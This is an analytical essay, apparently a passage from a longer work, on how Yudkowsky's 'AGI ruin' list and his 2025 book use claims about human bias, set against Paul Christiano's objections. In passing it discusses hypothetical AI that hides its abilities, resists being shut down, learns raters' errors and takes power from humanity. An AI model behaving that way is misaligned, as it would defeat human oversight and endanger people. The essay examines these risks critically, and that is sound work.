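In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Most concern alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. The table sorts these reasons by where Yudkowsky mainly puts the fault. The sorting is not his, and other readers might classify a few of them differently.

| Where the fault mainly lies | Points | Number |
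|---|---|---|
| The technical problem | 1 to 3, 6 to 36 | 34 |
| The people working on it | 37 to 41 | 5 |
| Institutions and competition between them | 4, 5, 42, 43 | 4 |

Some of the technical points also fault people's understanding or training. In point 2, on how an AI could gain power, Yudkowsky wrote that people fail to panic partly because of "a lack of appreciation for the incredible potential lethality of this thing". In point 3, on the need to succeed at the first critical attempt, he described most people as "flatly unprepared by their 'scientific' educations" for problems that no authority has mapped out.

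Other points involve competition. In point 6, Yudkowsky called for a task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". In point 26, he imagined DeepMind noticing a dangerous AI and refusing to run it, which would "let Facebook AI Research destroy the world two years later".

Point 20 is about a different kind of human error. People who rate an AI's answers during training make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which is close to the definition of a bias. Yudkowsky worried that an AI could learn these errors from the ratings. In 2008 he was concerned with bias in people judging a danger, but here human bias is part of what makes the AI dangerous. Without these five points, 29 about the technical problem would still remain.

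Two of the other points are also hard to classify. In point 38, Yudkowsky complained that safety researchers choose "problems on which they can appear to succeed", but he partly blamed the funding that rewards this. In point 43, he described a civilisation that has no plan and also leaves the work of finding flaws to "one tired guy with health problems", meaning himself.

The list names none of the biases in the 2008 catalogue and cites no experiment on judgement. When Yudkowsky explained why others had missed the danger, he mostly said they lacked skill. He wrote that he did not know how to teach people to "notice lethal difficulties without Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing you into noticing them". He also thought that brilliant people from other fields might not do well without quick feedback on their work.

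In point 41 of his list, Yudkowsky admitted that some of his analysis was certainly wrong, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. But he also took the fact that nobody else had written such a list as a sign that nobody else could. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no reason to prioritise. He pointed to a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, that described at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which overlapped with them. Researchers may not have written such a list because they had other priorities, so its absence is weak evidence that they couldn't.

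Readers of the list had a similar argument about "pivotal acts", Yudkowsky's term for something drastic that the first safe AGI would do to stop anyone building a dangerous one. One reader thought that people had avoided the subject because some treated AI safety as an entertaining puzzle and others wanted to sound respectable. Another replied that many researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with plenty of warning and no single project far ahead. On that view, no single act has to save the world, so people who hold it have a good reason not to spend time on pivotal acts.

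A third reader admitted keeping quiet partly because they presumed cleverer people were already considering the matter in private. This is diffusion of responsibility, and a person's own account of it is much better evidence than an opponent's guess. But it explains one reader's silence and doesn't support the idea that a pivotal act is necessary.

### Optimistic newcomers and cynical veterans

In point 37, Yudkowsky described how scientists often learn that a problem is hard. A young researcher starts out optimistic, ignores the warnings of older colleagues, fails, and eventually becomes a cynical veteran too. He again quoted the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as an example of early optimism. He argued that the first major failure with AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to become a veteran, and that people who suspect this should therefore adopt the veteran's view now.

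This argument is closely related to the planning fallacy. The students who finished their theses late had also imagined their work going to plan, but they did finish. Research on the planning fallacy shows that people underestimate how long a task will take, not that they are unable to do it. A delay in making AI safe would be fatal only if someone built a dangerous AI in the meantime and nobody could correct the mistake. Yudkowsky argued for both conditions elsewhere in the list, but they are claims about technology and competition, and the planning fallacy is not evidence for them.

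His advice to change one's mind in advance is sound in principle. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that a newcomer believes there is a 90 per cent chance that five years of work will lead her to give her plan a 20 per cent chance of success, and a 10 per cent chance that it will lead her to give it 95 per cent. Her estimate now should be

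0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5 per cent

If she says 80 per cent, she is ignoring disappointment that she already expects. But the calculation needs an estimate of how often optimistic researchers end up disappointed, and Dartmouth is a single case that Yudkowsky chose because it went badly. His essay on fire alarms describes two experts, Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939, who were far too pessimistic about something they soon achieved, so experience may make people less optimistic without making them more accurate.

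Christiano thought Yudkowsky's claims about scientific progress were not grounded in the history of science or in research experience. He mentioned two predictions he considered wrong. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were mistaken about the existence of the Higgs boson, and had expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Two errors are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but they are a reason to ask for evidence before accepting Yudkowsky's view of how research works.

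MIRI published a revised version of the list, last updated on 21 May 2025, without the passage on newcomers and veterans. It keeps 36 numbered points, followed by a shorter, unnumbered ending. Yudkowsky removed the comments on people's failings from points 2 and 3, along with the points about his own insight, brilliant outsiders and who else could have written the list. He kept the complaint that safety researchers choose problems they can appear to succeed at.

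He also wrote that the companies trying to build AGI show less caution than engineers making sure a bridge stays up. In his view, their immediate incentives are to make today's systems work, and these do not force them to solve the harder problems. Accusing the companies of lacking caution is more useful than accusing them of lacking talent, because outsiders can check it. They could compare how much work a company and a bridge builder each put into looking for flaws, although a fair comparison would also need to consider how well people understand each technology.

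The revised list still explains some disagreement psychologically. In point 15, Yudkowsky predicted that people would "rationalize" reasons to reject his comparison between AI training and human evolution. Christiano had argued against the comparison because people can deliberately shape AI training. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison and suggested a much more tentative conclusion. Calling such an objection a rationalisation in advance doesn't show that evolution is the better comparison.

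### Disasters that people could not believe in

In "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", chapter 12 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that people have often minimised or ignored catastrophic risks. Their examples include the sinking of the *Titanic* and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. They wrote that when the authorities insist that a disaster cannot happen, "human beings have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun".

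This passage is closer to the biases chapter than the 2022 list is, because it describes a weakness of people in general. The smoke-filled room is a small-scale example of the same weakness. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose their historical cases from disasters, so the cases cannot show how often calm authorities are right. Many other liners crossed the Atlantic safely with officers who were just as confident. People on the *Titanic* also had evidence of danger, because water was coming into the ship, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether anything comparable has happened yet.

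Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, reviewed the book in September 2025. The reviewers said they could not judge whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. They assessed only the arguments in chapter 12 about why people underestimate threats, which they connected with biases.

| Explanation in the book | The reviewers' name for it |
|---|---|
| Money, glory and interesting problems tempt people to carry on | Self-serving bias |
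| Scientists tend to be too optimistic in the early days of a field | Optimism bias |
| Nobody knows when an AI will start to hide its abilities, or when it will be too late to stop it | The tangible and the abstract, or being influenced more by what is easy to picture |

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated the effect of incentives with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. The reviewers added the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with a project because they have already spent so much on it, and fear of missing out, which Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, considered the strongest motive.

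The reviewers agreed that such factors were driving researchers, companies and governments "recklessly forward". But they had declined to say how dangerous the work was, and calling it reckless requires some view of the danger. A company that continues with a safe and profitable project out of greed or fear of missing out is not reckless.

Some of these explanations also involve no mistake about the danger. A researcher might believe there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and continue because a competitor would otherwise build the same system. The researcher may be right about both the danger and the competitor. A warning about biased judgement would not help in this case, but an agreement between the companies might.

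### People and "mere machines"

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discussed anthropomorphism, one of the errors in the AI chapter, alongside its opposite. They used "mechanomorphism" to mean thinking of an AI as a "mere machine" and so expecting it to be rigid and uncreative. They traced both errors to the assumption that a mind must resemble a human one to work at all.

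Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and said no machine would beat him. In February 1996 he played IBM's Deep Blue, which gave up a pawn in a way he found "wonderful and extremely human". He had thought a computer could not see the long-term value of such a move. He won that match and concluded that he had a few years left, but he lost the next one a year later.

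Deep Blue examined an enormous number of possible continuations (usually given as about 200 million positions a second, though the supplement has two billion) and judged each position by fairly simple rules. It had no intuition about pawns, but searching that far ahead was enough to find moves that a human would have needed imagination to find. Kasparov was wrong to conclude that the machine could not win because it lacked a human ability, though it did lack that ability.

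The example shows that a machine can do a task without doing it the way people do. It is weaker evidence that people generally underestimate machines. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40. Kasparov's mistake was also about what a machine could do, whereas much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is about what a machine would try to do and whether people could stop it.

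Yudkowsky and Soares suggested, as speculation, that people may make these errors because their brains handle animals and objects separately. They cited evidence that some people with brain damage can no longer recognise animals but still recognise objects, while others have the reverse problem. This is a real finding about vision, but it does not show that the same division affects how people judge computers. They did not mention the closest evidence in the AI chapter, an experiment in which students described Uncomp, a superintelligent computer, as if it had human limits.

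They were more careful to apply the charge to their own side. They rejected the argument that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid work, because it gives machines human feelings. They also rejected the idea that an AI will carry out an instruction until everyone is dead, without realising that people wanted something else. They argued that an AI that is good at predicting the world would know what people meant, and the danger is that it would not care. In both cases they dismissed a bad argument for a conclusion they share, as Yudkowsky had asked readers to do in 2008.

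However, avoiding both errors does not lead to their conclusion that an AI will pursue strange goals and be indifferent to people. That depends on how training shapes an AI, which they discuss in other chapters. Someone could reject both errors as firmly as they do and still expect training to produce a machine that follows instructions well.

### The catalogue continues elsewhere

Other writers kept the form of the 2008 chapter. In 2022, Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen posted a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, adapted from a 2015 essay by Landry, on biases that might distort judgements of extinction risk, particularly from AI. Each entry gives a bias's usual name, links to Wikipedia and explains how the bias could affect an assessment of the risk. The descriptions of the biases also come from Wikipedia, so readers have to look elsewhere for an assessment of the experiments behind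 them.

Landry and Ellen wrote that these biases affect everyone, and that groups have additional biases. They said they did not mean to criticise any particular person or organisation. They also did not try to establish any specific risk in the series, and left the methods for correcting bias to other work. In these respects they followed Yudkowsky's final caution more closely than he did in the 2022 list.

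But they also write in their introduction that Landry had found every approach to aligning AI unsound. A reader could easily infer that others reject this conclusion because of bias, although nothing in a list of biases supports it. Landry and Ellen also asked for "complete and full compensation for all bias" where extinction is possible. No known training comes close to achieving that. Even after long training by Alpert and Raiffa, people gave ranges that missed the true value about nine times as often as they should have.

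### Are the pessimists overconfident?

Christiano repeatedly accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence, one of the original biases, and called some of his claims "wildly overconfident". He still listed 19 points of agreement before 27 of disagreement. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, and that there might be no fire alarm. He also thought people tend to replace the possibility of a sudden AI coup with more boring stories that suit their existing views. The two men therefore agreed that the public misjudges AI, but disagreed about how much anyone could know.

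Christiano mostly pointed to gaps between Yudkowsky's arguments and his conclusions. He agreed that people would have to get alignment right at the first critical attempt, but argued that they could learn useful things beforehand by studying weaker systems and deliberately creating small versions of the problem. He thought the lack of second chances made the problem vastly harder for institutions, because nothing would force them to solve it in time, but not so much harder for scientists.

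Christiano gave a similar answer to Yudkowsky's point that MIRI had tried and failed to describe an AI that would let people shut it down. He said that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure was weak evidence that this problem has no solution. He also noted that Yudkowsky allowed for future AI systems finding ways around obstacles, but seldom for future researchers doing so.

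Christiano's complaints are each about a particular claim, which makes them a better way to accuse someone of overconfidence than citing a quiz about egg production. However, he acknowledged that he had mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them. Another researcher also questioned his claim that AI would make human alignment research obsolete before it understood much of the world better than people do, and he retracted it.

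The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders shows how doubt about an argument affects a near-certain forecast. Suppose that a pessimist's argument, if sound, makes the chance of catastrophe 99 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 30 per cent, the overall estimate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 85 per cent

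Yudkowsky's remark that his mistakes might not be in a hopeful direction partly answers the charge of overconfidence, since a mistake about one technical difficulty could hide a worse one. But serious doubt about the whole argument still lowers an estimate of the chance of catastrophe as high as 99 per cent. Even an 85 per cent chance would justify drastic action, so pessimists can concede some overconfidence without changing their advice.

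Pessimists can also answer Christiano by defending their claims about AI. One researcher whose expectations were closer to Yudkowsky's thought a new, more brain-like kind of AI might become able to destroy the world within a couple of years of being widely used, or even sooner. That would leave little time to learn from the small failures Christiano was relying on. Christiano put the chance of a "singularity", an extremely rapid transformation by AI, at about 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Another commenter thought Christiano would become noticeably more pessimistic if he raised the 2030 figure to 50 per cent.

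Yudkowsky also asked a researcher who had privately written down his disagreements with the list why he had not published them. He wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did, and he thought the same fear had kept people from sounding pessimistic until he spoke up himself. He was applying the idea of pluralistic ignorance to both sides, and he encouraged his critics to speak. The researcher replied that the list had made him more optimistic, because he had expected it to contain new obstacles and found none.

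*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces the disagreements to three main sources: how suddenly AI will become powerful, whether researchers can make AI built with roughly present methods safe, and what kinds of argument people should accept. Only the third is about how people reason, and it is a disagreement about standards of evidence, which identifying either man's biases would not settle.

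### From shared biases to differences in skill and incentives

| Work | Biases and experiments | Who makes the mistake | Does the author apply it to himself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases chapter, 2008 | Many of both | Everyone | Yes, with examples |
| MIRI, 2017 dialogue | Two biases, no experiments | People without a certain talent | Amber asks, but Coral gives no evidence |
| *Inadequate Equilibria*, 2017 | More about incentives than biases | Institutions, and people who defer too much | He recommends checking one's conclusions |
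| Yudkowsky, 2022 list | Neither | Safety researchers and AI organisations | He admits that some of it must be wrong |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025, with its supplement | Two errors, historical cases and a finding about brain damage | People in general, and those with a stake in AI | He and Soares reject bad arguments for their own side |
| Landry and Ellen, 2022 | Many biases, described from Wikipedia | Everyone | Only in general terms |

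The most lasting idea was that people cannot easily imagine a mind unlike their own, or a disaster unlike any they have seen. The experiments largely disappeared from later arguments. The studies of anchoring, scope neglect and calibration, which took up much of the biases chapter, play no part in the dialogue, the 2022 list or the supplement's page on anthropomorphism.

Some of this change is reasonable, because a bias that everyone has to the same degree cannot explain why one expert expects catastrophe and another does not. Skills and incentives vary between people, so they could explain the disagreement. Biases also vary in strength, but the experiments in the 2008 chapter mostly measured group averages, so they do not help much in deciding which of two experts is more biased.

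Explanations based on incentives are fairly easy to test. If salaries keep people from seeing the danger, experts in industry should be much less worried than academics. In Field's survey, the two groups gave similar answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn a dangerous AI off. The survey was small, and academics may also depend on AI companies for money or future jobs, but the results give little support to the idea that salaries explain much of the disagreement. Pessimists have incentives too, since some earn their living by warning about AI.

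Claims about skill are harder to test and easier to misuse. Someone who says that critics lack a rare talent can treat every objection as evidence that they lack it. Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions are better than other people's, they should also produce better predictions about events everyone can check. He offered to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky thought would show this. A good record would be some evidence of skill, though the extinction tournament found no meaningful link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.
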